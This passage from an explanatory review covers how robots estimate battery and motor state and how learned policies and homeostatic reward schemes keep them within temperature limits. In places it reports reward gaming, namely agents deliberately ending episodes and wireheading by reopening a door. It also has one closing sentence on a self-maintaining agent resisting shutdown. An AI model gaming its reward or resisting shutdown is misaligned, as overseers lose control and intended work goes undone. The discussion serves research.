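A simpler method, called an observer, keeps the model's parameters fixed and corrects only the current estimate when a sensor reading differs from the prediction. The Kalman filter is a common type that weights the model and the sensor according to the expected error of each. In *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) tested two observers that estimate the temperature of the grease inside a robot's gearbox, using a thermometer on the outside. When the starting temperature was correct, the model alone was more accurate, with an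 average error of 0.8 °C against 1.3 °C with the sensor. When the estimate started 10 °C too low, the model alone was still off by 5 °C after 13 minutes, while the observers were off by a little over 3 °C. An observer would therefore help a robot that restarts while still warm.

### How much energy is left?

A battery's state of charge is the charge it holds as a fraction of its present capacity. Its state of health is its present capacity as a fraction of its original capacity.

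A controller can estimate how much charge is left in a cell by counting the charge that flows in and out. However, small errors in the current sensor add up, and the estimate depends on knowing the cell's capacity. Suppose the controller assumes that a cell holds 100 ampere-hours when age has reduced it to 75. After the full cell has delivered 60, the controller shows 40% remaining, but the true figure is 20%.

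A machine can check the count against the cell's voltage. A resting cell's voltage falls as the cell empties, along a curve that depends on its chemistry. Under load, the voltage is lower by roughly the current times the internal resistance. Many estimators combine these relations in a small circuit model and use a Kalman filter to correct the charge estimate. The correction depends on accurate values for the curve and the resistance, and both change as the cell ages.

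Cornejo, Meyer-Schwickerath and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell*, showed that a program can learn the health and charge of battery cells from ordinary operation. Their system stored energy in 324 used cells of a type common in early electric cars, with no record of their past use. They modeled each cell's voltage curve as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an estimate of its own uncertainty, and fitted it together with the cell's charge and resistance. After 12.5 hours of data, the median cell had a health of 75%. Two cells had only 48% and 38%, and each limited the other eleven cells in its module.

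A simpler model that used only each module's total voltage missed these weak cells. It overestimated the modules' health by up to 31% and their charge by up to 23%. A robot with such an estimator could start a trip that it can't finish because its weakest cell runs out of charge.

Neural-network estimators have a mixed record. *StateFormer* (2026) reports an error of about 0.02%, even at temperatures above its training range, but all 50 of its cells were simulated. The health estimates in *NOCE-Net* (2026) were wrong by 6 to 9% on one battery dataset and by 20 to 43% on the others. The *NOCE-Net* results are probably the better guide to a robot's battery, which will not age exactly as a simulator predicts.

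Battery health readings in commercial products can be less accurate than the research suggests. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, followed 1,114 electric vehicles for about a year. They measured how much charge each battery took in between two fixed voltages during slow charging, a method that tracked true capacity well in the laboratory. Among small electric trucks, measured capacity differed by about 25% between the most and least heavily used quarters, but the health figures from the trucks' own electronics differed by only 0.4 percentage points. The better estimate needed only voltage and current, which were available to the built-in software, but the software failed to use this information or to report it.

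### When the estimate goes out of date

Estimating the present state is the only one of the three tasks that machines can largely learn, because sensors keep providing measurements to check the predictions against. But a fitted model is reliable only in conditions close to those it was fitted in. Ségas and colleagues recorded their data indoors, away from wind and direct sun, and measured the room temperature with a separate sensor. A Go2 on a hot roof would need to measure the air temperature itself, and its model might need an extra term for sunlight. Bauer and colleagues tested their gearbox without a load, but their model still could not reproduce a rapid drop in the grease temperature whenever the gears stopped. They suspect the temperature drops because the grease sinks to the bottom of the housing.

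Ageing changes the parameters themselves. Relearning can keep up if the sensors detect the change and the model attributes it to the right cause. Cornejo and colleagues describe an earlier battery model that wrongly recorded an age-related shift in the cell's voltage curve as a change in resistance.

A broken sensor can distort a relearning model in the same way. When Kawaharazuka and colleagues simulated a thermometer stuck at 30 °C, the program changed its parameters to describe a motor whose housing hardly warms. The researchers added an alarm for parameters that move too far from their values at the start of the session, and it went off after about 400 seconds. Because the alarm only measures change within a session, the program could treat a sensor's slow drift over many months as ageing of the motor.

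## Can a robot learn to stay below a given temperature?

A robot can learn to stay below a given temperature if people specify the limit. In 2025 and 2026, several groups each set a limit and trained robots to move in ways that stayed within it. The robots could then walk or hold a pose for much longer without overheating. The main difficulty was that most motors heat up over many minutes, whereas reinforcement learning works best when an action changes the reward within seconds.

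To teach a robot to keep a motor below its temperature limit, the penalty has to begin before the motor reaches the limit, and it has to depend on how fast the motor is warming. If the robot lost points only while the motor was above the limit, the movements that heated the motor would carry no penalty. The robot would then go on losing points whatever it did, because a hot motor cools slowly even when it is idle.

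### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function is a quantity that is positive while a system is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. For a motor with temperature T and limit Tmax, the simplest choice is the remaining margin, Tmax − T. The control barrier condition is then

−dT/dt + γ(Tmax − T) ≥ 0

where dT/dt is the rate of warming and γ is a positive constant (not the discount factor, which has the same symbol). In other words, the motor may warm by at most γ(Tmax − T) degrees per second. It can warm quickly while it is far below the limit, and more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. At the limit it may not warm at all, and above the limit it has to cool.

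*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory behind this. If a controller satisfies the condition at every moment, a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. If noise or an error in the model pushes the system out anyway, the same condition brings it back. Some earlier versions were stricter and never let the safety margin shrink, so a cold motor could not warm up even by one degree.

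### Olaf's neck

Müller and colleagues used the condition to train Olaf, Disney's walking snowman. Olaf has a large, heavy head on a slim neck, with small motors inside a costume, and these motors often overheated in early experiments. The researchers described the temperature of a neck motor with the single-lump model, written in terms of the torque τ:

dT/dt = −α(T − Tₐ) + βτ²

The first term is cooling and the second is heat from the current. The fitted values were α = 0.038, β = 0.377 and a surrounding temperature Tₐ of 43.94 °C. The researchers set Tmax to 80 °C and γ to 0.312. Putting this equation into the barrier condition gives the largest torque that the condition allows at each temperature:

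τ² ≤ [α(T − Tₐ) + γ(Tmax − T)] / β

At 70 °C, the numerator is 0.038 × 26.06 + 0.312 × 10 = 4.11. Dividing by 0.377 gives 10.9, whose square root is 3.3. The table shows the same calculation at four temperatures, with torque presumably in newton-metres.

| Motor temperature | Fastest warming allowed | Largest torque allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 3.12 °C per second | 3.3 |
| 75 °C | 1.56 °C per second | 2.7 |
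| 80 °C | none | 1.9 |
| 85 °C | must cool by 1.56 °C per second | 0 |

The motor can still work at 80 °C because a torque of 1.9 produces heat exactly as fast as the motor loses it. At 85 °C, only an idle motor cools fast enough to meet the condition, and Müller and colleagues chose γ so that it just does. They also clipped the temperatures in the policy's input and in the penalty to between 70 and 85 °C. Without the upper bound, a very hot motor would break the condition even with no torque, and the robot would be penalized whatever it did.

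The condition limits how fast the motor warms, not the temperature it would eventually reach. At 70 °C, the condition allows a torque of 3.3, which would heat the motor to about 152 °C if held indefinitely. This is safe only if the robot can reduce the torque within the next few seconds.

Olaf could break the condition during training, but the simulation calculated how far each neck motor broke it and subtracted twice that amount from the reward. At 70 °C, a motor exerting a torque of 2.5 warms by 1.4 °C per second, which is within the allowance, so Olaf loses no points. At 80 °C, the same motor warms by 1 °C per second when it should not warm at all, and Olaf loses about two points. Olaf also loses points for holding its head at the wrong angle, with two points corresponding to an error of about 13° in one neck joint. Near the limit, a slightly wrong pose can therefore score better than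 a correct one that overheats the motor.

The researchers tested the result on the real robot by having it look upward while slowly turning its head from side to side. Under a policy trained without the penalty, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the experiment to prevent damage. With the penalty, the motor heated up much more slowly. The policy used less torque well before the limit, with almost the same accuracy. As the motor approached 80 °C, the policy brought the head closer to horizontal, which took more torque at first but less from then on. When the same motion continued for an hour, the motor averaged 77.3 °C over the final minute, and the joints were off by an average of 0.14 radians (8°).

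This result covers a single motion on a single robot, though Müller and colleagues also report that the penalty prevented overheating in extended deployments. The penalty does not provide the guarantee that Ames and colleagues proved, which applies only when a controller satisfies the condition at every moment, for instance because a filter corrects its commands at run time. The penalty is one term in the total reward, so a policy can break the condition whenever doing so gains more from the other terms.

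Olaf's neck was also a relatively easy case, because its motors heat up fast. The fitted α implies a time constant of about 26 seconds, so a bad pose clearly affects the temperature almost at once. The leg motors of a walking robot take tens of minutes to heat up.

### Why slow heating is hard to learn from

In Ségas and colleagues' model of the Go2, ten extra watts of heat eventually warm a motor by about 20 °C, but by only half a degree in the first 20 seconds. During that time, a gait that will overheat the robot produces almost the same temperatures as one that won't.

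Training usually accounts for only a short time ahead. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set-up that many later studies of walking robots have adopted. Thousands of simulated robots walk at the same time, and each starts again when it falls or after 20 seconds. The program updates the policy every few dozen time steps. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when there were fewer than 25 time steps between updates, which is half a second of walking.

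A second network, the critic, makes up for these short samples by estimating the total reward still to come. In principle, it could learn that slightly warmer motors now mean a shutdown in 15 minutes. But it would have to distinguish the effect of half a degree on the reward from much larger effects, such as those of stumbles and changes of terrain.

Longer episodes alone would not solve this, because discounting shrinks distant rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), about a program that played a long and complex video game, defines an agent's time horizon, or how far ahead it looks, as the length of one step divided by one minus the discount factor. The program took a step every 0.133 seconds and had a horizon of about 180 seconds, or 1,350 steps. Further training with longer horizons made it win more often, though the gains diminished.

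A robot that acts 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of two seconds. A 20-minute horizon would cover 60,000 steps and need a discount factor of about 0.99998.

The barrier penalty avoids part of the problem, because the rate of warming responds to torque immediately. But that rate also depends on how warm the motor already is. The motor in the earlier example settles at 85 °C in a 25 °C room, with a time constant of 27 minutes. It warms by more than two degrees a minute when it starts cold, but by only 0.2 degrees a minute at 80 °C under the same load. A penalty on warming therefore depends partly on the temperature at which the simulation started, as well as on how well the robot walks.

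### Teaching a quadruped with temperature readings

Qian and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to all twelve motors of a Unitree A1, with a limit of 60 °C. Their policy received the motor temperatures as an input. Because a motor can heat up only a little in a 20-second episode, they started the simulated motors at random temperatures, many close to the limit and some up to 10 °C above it. They also added uneven loads and steady outside forces, since an unloaded robot rarely overheats.

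The researchers then put 3 kg on the real robot's back and had it walk over flat ground outdoors at one metre per second. The front-left knee motor overheated after seven minutes under a policy trained without the temperature penalty. The new policy kept all the motors below 60 °C for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty. The motors started the two walks at different temperatures, which the researchers could not control outdoors.

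A simulation showed how the policy reduced the heat. The robot carried its body higher, tilted it more, took quicker steps and bent its joints less. In this posture, a given joint torque produces more upward force on the body, much as standing tall tires a person's knees less than crouching. The motors therefore needed less torque for the legs to push on the ground about as hard as before.

However, the robot also walked like this when its motors were cool. Qian and colleagues write that the cautious posture limits its mobility and hinders it on steep slopes and stairs.

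Wan, Qian and colleagues measured this over-caution in simulation. They trained one policy for agile walking that ignored heat, and another that combined walking and temperature control in one network. They then commanded sudden changes of speed. The combined policy responded slowly when the motors started at 58 °C, just below the limit, and even when they started at 30 °C.

The combined policy did even worse on rough terrain. When the researchers trained it for temperature on stairs and slopes, it ended up standing still, so they had to do that part of the training on nearly flat ground to get a usable policy for comparison. That policy regularly fell or got stuck on simulated stairs, and it left its path in half the trials on slopes. These failures are weaker evidence of over-caution than the slow responses, because the agile policy was trained on stairs throughout and the combined one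 was not.

To address this, Wan and colleagues left the agile policy unchanged and trained a second policy to correct it. The agile policy outputs a position for each joint, and the second adds an adjustment based partly on the motor temperatures. Training penalizes large adjustments, which discourages the second policy from intervening while the motors are cool. It also penalizes warming, and that penalty becomes steep above about 50 °C.

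The researchers tested the pair on a simulated robot carrying 3 kg on stairs with 10 cm steps and on 20° slopes. In trials starting at 30 °C, the pair did about as well as the agile policy alone. In trials starting at 58 °C, the agile policy overheated about 70% of the time and the pair less than 10%. But the pair strayed off course in about 70% of those trials on stairs and 45% on slopes, often avoiding heat by turning away from the climb.

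The physical A1 carried 3 kg along a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. With the agile policy alone, a knee motor passed 60 °C after about five minutes, less than halfway round. With the combined policy, the motors stayed cool but the robot fell going down stairs. With the corrective policy, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes and no motor reached 50 °C, so it could presumably have kept going. The outdoor test never reached the temperatures at which the simulated robot began to stray.

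### Penalizing the temperature a gait will lead to

Ségas and colleagues removed temperature from the policy's input. They relied on the fact that a steady gait determines the temperature at which each motor will settle. That temperature does not depend on how warm the motor is now, and it changes as soon as the robot walks differently. A penalty on this final temperature therefore responds to the robot's movements within a single stride.

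During training, the simulation keeps running averages of each joint's speed and squared torque over about one second. It puts these averages into the heat network fitted to the Go2 and calculates the temperatures that all twelve motors would eventually reach in 30 °C air. The averages are enough because a motor's heat capacity smooths out the variation within a stride.

The model also needs the walking speed, since moving air cools the motors. The researchers used the instructed speed because, with the measured speed, the policy could have exploited the reward by making the robot walk faster than instructed to lower its predicted temperatures.

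The next step is to turn twelve temperatures into one penalty. Since a single hot motor shuts the robot down, an average would hide the problem. Ségas and colleagues rescaled each temperature so that 40 °C counts as 0 and 80 °C as 1, then combined the values x₁ to x₁₂ as follows:

penalty = [(x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12]^(1/20)

Raising the values to the twentieth power makes the penalty depend mostly on the hottest motors. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and eleven for 60 °C, the penalty is 0.88. If the same total is spread evenly, with all twelve heading for about 62 °C, the penalty is 0.54. An ordinary average would be 0.54 in both cases. A penalty on the differences between motors would also have encouraged the robot to spread the heat, but the robot could have reduced that penalty by heating up its cool motors.

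The researchers added this penalty only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the simulated robot could already handle stairs and slopes. Under the resulting policy, the robot walked with straighter legs and a level body, whereas it crouched under the baseline policy.

With 5 kg on its back, the Go2 walked for 174 minutes under the new policy, after lasting 19 minutes with the baseline. It covered 10 km before its battery ran out, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. The new policy was at a disadvantage because its room was warmer, at 26 °C compared with 22 °C for the baseline. The robot drew 142 watts instead of 244, which helped the battery last.

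In a test without a load, on a factory circuit with a steep staircase and a ramp, the baseline overheated after 111 minutes and 25 laps. The new policy completed 47 laps in 193 minutes on one battery, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C. The new policy lost little agility in simulation, where its speed on stairs missed the target of 0.8 metres per second by about 0.02 to 0.03 more than the baseline's did.

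The baseline was easy to beat, however. In simulation with 5 kg and air at 30 °C, its hottest motor was on course to reach about 131 °C. Ségas and colleagues also trained a version with a much heavier penalty on squared torque and no heat model, which lowered that figure to 80 °C, compared with 72 °C for their policy with the heat model. A simple torque penalty therefore gave most of the improvement. It might also have been enough to prevent a shutdown in the 26 °C room, though with much less margin, but the endurance runs on the robot did not include that version.

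A policy without temperature readings also cannot react to a hot day. Each extra degree of air temperature raises the motors' final temperatures by about a degree, so the 14 °C margin would disappear when the air reaches around 40 °C. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate program that slows the robot down when their model predicts overheating.

The table lists the three main hardware comparisons. Each time comes from a single walk. The times show that each method worked in its own setting, but not which is best, because the robots, loads and limits differed.

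| | Qian and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Ségas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and load | A1, 3 kg | A1, 3 kg | Go2, 5 kg |
| Ground | Flat, outdoors | Mixed, with stairs, outdoors | Flat, indoors |
| Air temperature | Not stated | Not stated | 22 °C before, 26 °C after |
| Limit | 60 °C | 60 °C | About 86 °C |
| Policy receives motor temperatures | Yes | Yes, in the corrective part | No |
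| Time before thermal training | 7 minutes | About 5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Time after thermal training | Over 26 minutes, battery empty | About 13 minutes, route finished | 174 minutes, battery empty |

### Staying cool without a temperature penalty

Some teams have managed heat without making temperature part of the reward. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Go2 with wheels for feet. As the robot rolled, its legs gradually spread outward, which seemed to put a growing load on the hip motors. The researchers rewarded the robot for lifting its feet now and then, guessing that this would bring the legs back under the body.

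On long runs, the manufacturer's controller had concentrated heat in certain motors until the robot shut down. Using the foot-lifting gait on flat ground and a separate policy for stairs, the robot completed a route of about 2.8 km, including pavements and a park, and never stopped because of overheating. The researchers worked out what caused the heat and how to deal with it, and the policy learned only the movement.

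*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes entering a Unitree G1 humanoid in the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. In early trials, the robot's built-in protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. The team left temperature out of the policy's inputs and reward because they considered motor heating difficult to simulate. Their simulation did include a simple heat model, but only to weaken the motors as they warmed, so that the policy would learn to keep running with weaker motors. They also penalized squared torque in the hottest joints, which swing the legs forward and back, and attached metal plates to carry heat away from the motors.

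On race day, the robot also followed a fixed, hand-written rule based on the temperature of its hottest motor-drive circuit. Above 120 °C, the rule lowers the robot's top speed to two metres per second over four seconds. At 127 °C, it stops the robot, just below the built-in cutoff of 130 °C. In the 1,500 metres, at a steady commanded speed, the temperature rose from 53 to 119 °C over nearly eight minutes, so the rule never took effect. In the 100 metres, the temperature reached 120 °C after 22 seconds, and the robot slowed down shortly before the finish.

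The G1 finished both races, but the team did not run a proper comparison because it could not risk the robot falling. So nobody can say how much of the success came from the training and how much from the plates, the rule and the choice of pace.

Better cooling is the hardware alternative to training. In April 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran the Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. A liquid system adapted from the company's phones cooled its motors. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), the roboticist Yanran Ding says that motors can already manage short distances and that cooling is the bottleneck over long ones. Liquid cooling adds weight and cost and uses power, as Ségas and colleagues point out, but it lets the motors work harder, whereas training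 can only find movements that need less work from them.

### Where the limits came from

People chose the temperature limit for each of these robots. Müller and colleagues arrived at 80 °C by experiment and included what they call a conservative safety margin. Inami and colleagues observed that the G1 cut out at 130 °C and set their two thresholds below that. Ségas and colleagues used the shutdown temperature that Unitree had built into the Go2, and chose 40 °C as the point where the penalty starts.

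Unitree also makes the A1, for which Qian, Wan and their colleagues set the limit at 60 °C, about 26 °C below the Go2's shutdown temperature. The Go2 may have tougher motors, sensors in a different place, or a smaller safety margin. This kind of training can't reveal the reason, because the simulated motors follow the heat equations at any temperature and never burn out. If Müller and colleagues had entered 100 °C as Tmax, the same procedure would have taught Olaf to hold its neck motor near 100 °C, the temperature at which they stopped their experiment to protect the motor.

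## Can internal needs take the place of a task reward?

Robots that learned to stay cool earned most of their reward for moving as instructed and lost some of it for running hot. Other researchers base the whole reward on the agent's internal needs, and expect useful behaviour, such as searching for energy, to develop because it meets those needs. Simulated agents trained this way have learned to find food and water and to stay warm. But a designer still has to choose the needs and their set points, and an agent whose needs are satisfied has no reason to do any other work.

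### Reward as a fall in drive

The main theory of this kind is homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. They describe an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature or stored energy. The drive D is the distance from that point to the set point, which lies in the same space. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D, so the reward is negative when an action increases D.

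Suppose a robot is 3 units too hot and 4 units short of energy. If its drive is the straight-line distance from its target state, the drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Cooling down completely would reduce the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Recharging completely would reduce it to 3, for a reward of 2, so the robot has more to gain from recharging first.

In this example, recharging earns 2 while the robot is hot but would earn 4 if it were cool. One unmet need makes it less rewarding to satisfy another. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar competition in animals, where hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

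Straight-line distance is too simple because it makes each mouthful worth the same to an animal with only one unmet need, however hungry it is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula, which raises each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root, where n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single deviation of 10 gives a drive of 100. Reducing it to 9 gives a reward of 19, while reducing a deviation of 2 to 1 gives a reward of only 3.

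This version also makes the agent cautious. A guaranteed deviation of 2 gives a drive of 4, whereas an even chance of a deviation of 0 or 4 gives an average drive of 8. The agent therefore prefers frequent small deviations to rare large ones.

However, the distance depends on the units the designer chooses. If the robot's 3 units of heat are degrees Celsius, switching to Fahrenheit makes them 5.4 and raises the drive to about 6.7. Cooling now gives a reward of 2.7 and recharging only 1.3, so the robot would cool down first, even though its condition has not changed.

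### Why later rewards have to count for less

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its deviations as small as possible over time, provided that it discounts the future. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later and so on, with γ as the discount factor. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on. Collecting the terms for each drive gives the theorem in one line:

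(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The left side is the total discounted reward. The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later deviations on the right side. The proof assumes that the agent eventually reaches its set point, but the equation also holds for an agent that runs forever, as long as its drive stays bounded.

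Without discounting, γ is 1 and the sum of deviations disappears from the equation. The total reward then depends only on where the agent starts and ends. If a robot's drive goes from 5 to 9 and back to 5, the robot loses 4 units of reward on the way up and regains 4 on the way down, so at γ = 1 the detour doesn't change the total. At γ = 0.9, the later gain is worth only 3.6, so the detour lowers the total by 0.4.

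This is a problem for a robot whose motors heat up slowly, because it needs a discount factor of about 0.99998. If its drive jumps from 5 to 9 for one second, or fifty steps, its discounted return falls by about 1.6 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.004 at γ = 0.99998. The robot still has a strong reason to avoid lasting deviations, but almost none to avoid short ones.

The agent must also judge correctly how its actions affect its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the value of food from its taste, before digestion changes their internal state. Saccharin tastes as if it will relieve hunger but contains no energy, so an animal may keep seeking it. A robot that computes its reward from a faulty charge estimate could make the same mistake by returning to a charger whose current never reaches its weakest cell.

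### Acting before a need arises

A thermostat reacts only after the temperature changes, but an agent that maximizes future reward can act earlier. Keramati and Gutkin tested this idea against a rat experiment that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. Each day the rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in response to the cue.

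In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent sees a cue and chooses between a warming response and doing nothing. An hour later, simulated ethanol lowers its temperature. If the agent warms up early, its temperature first moves away from the set point, which reduces its reward, but the later drop is smaller. The agent values each choice by the discounted reward over the following 24 hours. The average preference for warming up across 500 simulated agents grew with experience, and the average drop in temperature shrank. When the cue came without ethanol, the agents overshot the set point as the rats had.

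A robot could similarly learn to cool its motors before a long climb. But the simulated agent had an easier problem, because it had only two options and the cue always predicted the same disturbance.

Moving away from the set point can also help when two internal variables affect each other. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as an example. When an infection disturbs the immune system, the body raises its temperature to help fight the infection. This increases the temperature error for a while but reduces the total error over the whole illness.

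### Agents in simulated worlds

Researchers have since combined homeostatic rewards with deep neural networks, which can learn from camera images and control many joints. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies without being rewarded for movement, because they needed food and had to move to reach it. The method has also worked on a physical robot, according to the same review.

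An agent with several needs may do better with a separate learner for each need than with one learner for all of them. Dulberg and others, cited by Yoshida and colleagues, had such learners compete to choose the next action, and their results suggest that this improves efficiency in complex environments.

*EVAAA* (Essential Variables in Autonomous and Adaptive Agents; Lee et al., 2025) introduced a three-dimensional virtual world for training and testing such agents. The agent has four essential variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. Hunger and thirst grow with time, and eating or drinking reduces them. The reward is the fall in the variables' squared deviation from their set points, and this definition is the same in every environment. An episode ends if any variable leaves its permitted range.

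The agent can move forward, turn left or right, eat, or do nothing. It receives its four internal variables along with a small camera image, smells from nearby objects, temperature readings and a signal for collisions. Training has four levels of difficulty:

- At the first level, the agent searches for resources in open fields.
- The second adds obstacles such as rocks and bonfires, and landmarks that show where resources are.
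- The third adds partial walls. In its harder version, food appears in only one region, chosen at random for each episode.
- The fourth adds a predator and a cycle of day and night that affects temperature and visibility.

Seven further tests put the agent in situations it did not meet in training. In one, it chooses between two resources, and the better choice depends on which need is greater. Others require it to weigh food against the risk of injury, or to change its plan when an internal variable suddenly shifts.

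The researchers compared three standard learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, PPO adjusts the policy directly, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. DreamerV3 survived longest overall. DQN and PPO survived only in the easiest version of the first level, and DreamerV3's performance fell sharply after the harder version of the third level. All three did better on the complex levels when they worked through the easier ones first.

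Eight people also took the tests and succeeded almost every time, far ahead of every algorithm. Part of that gap reflects their experience of the real world, since people already know what fire and predators are. DreamerV3 was again the best of the three algorithms, but harder training did not consistently improve its results. All three learned from the same internal reward, so the comparison can't show whether internal needs make a better reward than a task would.

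When the researchers removed the four internal variables from the agent's observations, it failed to learn at all. An agent with several needs has to know which is the most urgent. The Go2 that walked until its battery was empty had no temperature readings, but it could use one cool gait all the time.

### The interoceptive AI proposal

The group behind EVAAA has a broader proposal called interoceptive AI, in which internal states would affect how an agent learns and what it pays attention to, as well as its reward. Lee, Oh and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, and Nature Machine Intelligence published the work in August 2026.

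The design has three steps. First, the designer separates the variables inside the agent from those outside and gives each group its own rules of change. Second, the designer allows only selected interactions between the groups. In a robot, for example, the air temperature might affect a motor's winding only through the motor's housing. Third, the designer derives the main reward from the internal variables.

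Lee and colleagues call internal states a "universal and valuable context". A robot that moves from an office to a forest will see unfamiliar objects, but a low battery means the same thing in both places. Lee and colleagues hope this stability will help with two old problems in machine learning.

Internal needs could help an agent decide when to explore and when to rely on what it already knows. Well-fed fruit flies explore widely, while underfed ones tend to stay with known patches of food. Lee and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent could adjust its exploration to its needs in a similar way. The rule would need an exception, because a robot with a low battery and no known charger has to explore.

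The other problem is that neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. In animals, chemical signals called neuromodulators change how strongly brain cells respond. An artificial version could use the internal state to select which part of a network is active, so that learning in one situation would leave the other parts intact. Other researchers have reduced forgetting with networks of this kind, but Lee and colleagues leave the details of linking exploration to internal needs in deep networks for future work. EVAAA tested ordinary algorithms with an internal reward, so its results are not evidence for this part of the proposal.

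*A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the publication, adds that the researchers do not regard such regulation as evidence of consciousness. Robots already monitor their battery charge and temperature without any sign that they feel either.

### When a short excursion is fatal

An agent that minimizes the sum of its deviations can still destroy itself. For example, a small motor that heats and cools quickly might have a set point of 60 °C and burn out at 95 °C. One plan heats it to 100 °C for a single step and then returns it to 60 °C. Another holds it at 61 °C for 100 steps. With straight-line distance and γ = 0.99, the discounted deviations add up to 40 for the first plan and about 63 for the second, so the agent chooses the first plan even though it burns out the motor.

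A steeper drive function helps only in some cases. If the drive is the square of the deviation, the fatal plan scores 1,600 and the mild one still scores about 63, so the agent makes the right choice. But 100 steps at 66 °C would score about 2,280, and the agent would again choose to burn out the motor.

The mistake is assuming that the motor can return to 60 °C after reaching 100 °C. If the simulation ends the episode when the motor burns out, the agent loses 40 on the way up and never earns the reward for cooling down. With straight-line distance, the fatal plan then leads to a total loss of 40 instead of 0.4, so the agent avoids it.

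Ending the episode can have the opposite effect if the agent instead loses points at every step in proportion to its deviation, because death then stops the losses. With γ = 0.99, an agent stuck at a deviation of 5 would lose up to 500 points by staying alive, so dying would be the better option unless the penalty for it were larger. In EVAAA's maze test, some agents deliberately let their episodes end when they couldn't find food. They had learned to do this in training, where a new episode gave them a fresh start.

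Another remedy is to reward the agent for its chance of surviving many steps into the future. Simulated agents with rewards derived from this aim have learned to eat food and avoid poison. All of these remedies still require somebody to specify the conditions under which the agent dies.

Keramati and Gutkin argue that an agent can learn to avoid fatal states without ever visiting them. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit in either direction on each trial. At first it moved at random, but every step away from the set point brought a punishment, which made the same step less likely next time. Even with random movement, the chance of ten steps in a row in the wrong direction is only about one in a thousand. Over a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set point.

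The result depends on how far away the fatal state is. Across 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so at least one agent would have died if the fatal point had been at 50. Each agent could also reverse its last step at once, which a robot with a hot, slow-cooling motor cannot do. Every punishment depended on the set point, so the agents never had to discover which direction was dangerous.

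### What does a satisfied machine do?

The theorem also implies that the discounted total reward can't exceed D₀, because the drive is never negative. For a robot that starts cool and fully charged, D₀ is zero, so the best possible total is also zero. The robot can achieve this by resting on its charger forever.

Animals can't rest forever because their bodies constantly use energy. Designers can imitate this by making an agent's needs grow over time, but meeting those needs may still have little to do with the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines this problem, which it calls wireheading, in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has growing needs to explore, grasp objects and open things. Closing the door satisfies the need to open things just as opening it does, so an agent could keep that need low by opening and closing the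 same door without ever reaching the goal.

Adding a task reward shifts the temperature or charge level that the agent tries to maintain. Keramati and Gutkin derived the size of this shift to explain overeating. They assumed that eating very tasty food gives a bonus reward T on top of the reward for reducing the drive. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion raises the internal state by K, the agent behaves as if its set point were higher by T/(2K).

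The same formula applies to a robot whose work heats its motor. Suppose the set point is 60 °C, and each job warms the motor by 2 °C and earns a reward of 40 points. The robot will behave as if its set point were 60 + 40/(2 × 2) = 70 °C. Doubling the reward for each job would raise this to 80 °C.

The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) combines a task reward with a penalty for leaving preferred ranges of variables such as thermal load and actuator strain. A weight sets how much the penalty counts, and the paper suggests that this may keep success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. A fixed weight can't guarantee that if the penalty is finite, because a large enough task reward will outweigh it.

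Meeting internal needs and completing a task sometimes require the same behavior. AlphaGalileo gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends an operation when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level, because it has to keep working to complete its mission. Somebody still has to give the rover that mission. Rewarding an agent for maintaining its own condition also doesn't necessarily make it safer, because it might resist being switched off.

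### Can set points move or evolve?

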